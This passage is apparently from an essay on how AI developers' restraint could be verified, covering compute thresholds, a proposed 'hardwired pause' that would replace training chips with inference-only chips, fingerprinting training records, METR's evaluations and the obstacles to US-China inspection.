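According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training computation. Inspectors who watched only for unusually rapid growth in computation would have missed this acceleration.

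Governments could lower the threshold every year to keep up. A company can revise its own pledge in a day, while a treaty would need a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which let two thirds of its members tighten limits for everyone. But each reduction would bring more organisations under the rule. Few organisations can assemble 16,000 advanced chips, but a university or a medium-sized company might own 440. Verification would have to become more intrusive to keep preventing the same capability.

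### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 an interdisciplinary group of researchers proposed restricting what chips can do, which would reduce the need to monitor how people use them. Three of them, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised the idea in Mint. Under a "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but keep making chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Some of these inference chips would have an approved model's design and weights built into the circuits, so they could run that model quickly but not practically train a new one.

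Existing chips could still train models, so governments would phase them out as the new ones became available. Scientists could use training chips for declared research in internationally governed "preserves". The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more. They accept that someone could secretly train a small model on one computer. But a model well beyond today's frontier would require hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the owner would have to convince the world that it was using them for something else.

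Replacing training chips with chips that can only run inference is a promising answer to the difficulty of telling training from ordinary use. A data centre that contained only inference chips would need much less monitoring, and customers would keep today's AI services. The change would also be harder to reverse than a pledge, because a country that abandoned it would have to start making training chips again before it could develop frontier AI at full speed.

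The professors themselves say that much depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model beyond today's frontier would now need 300,000 chips. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, the same run would need only five. If efficiency grew by 50% a year instead, the run would need about 5,200 chips, which inspectors might still be able to find. A pause would probably slow efficiency research, since researchers test new training methods on training chips. But a decade-long pause would be hard to sustain unless efficiency gains fell far below their recent rate.

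Existing chips are another weakness. The professors warn that a pause might not last without a sufficiently comprehensive census of them, and Google's stock shows how much a small counting error could miss. A dangerous flaw in a built-in model could also be hard to repair if someone found it after the chips were made. Today's leading developers would have their models in the approved hardware and face no new competitors, so the professors want regulation to keep them from exploiting their position.

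No company could bring about a hardwired pause by example. If Anthropic bought only inference chips, other developers would buy the training chips it left behind. The United States and its partners could do more, because they control much of the supply of chip-making equipment. But acting without China would give Chinese factories a strong reason to make their own training chips. For the pause to hold, Beijing would have to let outsiders monitor those factories, and it would be unlikely to agree unless they monitored American and Taiwanese production too.

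### What a leader can show on its own

A company can still make its restraint much easier to believe. It could announce the planned date and size of a training run, let evaluators confirm the plan and, if it postpones the run, let them report whether it kept to the new date. METR's team was already inside Anthropic in November. If METR confirmed that Anthropic had been ready to begin pretraining and had waited, that would answer much of Tech Trenches' objection that outsiders never saw the original date.

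A developer could also give a third party a digital fingerprint of its training records, a short code that would no longer match the records if anyone altered them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but the developer couldn't later replace the records without being caught. The developer could therefore wait to disclose sensitive details until they no longer mattered commercially.

This kind of openness can spread. Microsoft published its perplexity score soon after OpenAI did, though no rule required it. Anthropic had not done so by early December, but Mowshowitz points out that securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December because it has just listed its shares. American companies could learn a good deal about one another this way, since they share a legal system and an evaluator such as METR can work inside several of them on the public's behalf.

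A Chinese government that already suspects American motives may not accept METR's word, because METR is American and depends on American companies for access. It might trust evidence its own specialists gathered, but an American company could hardly give them access to its systems without Washington's approval. American openness also wouldn't show what was happening in a Chinese data centre. Satellite images and sales records could suggest how many chips it held. To learn what those chips were computing, the United States would need China to admit inspectors or accept monitoring devices, and China would probably demand the same access in return.
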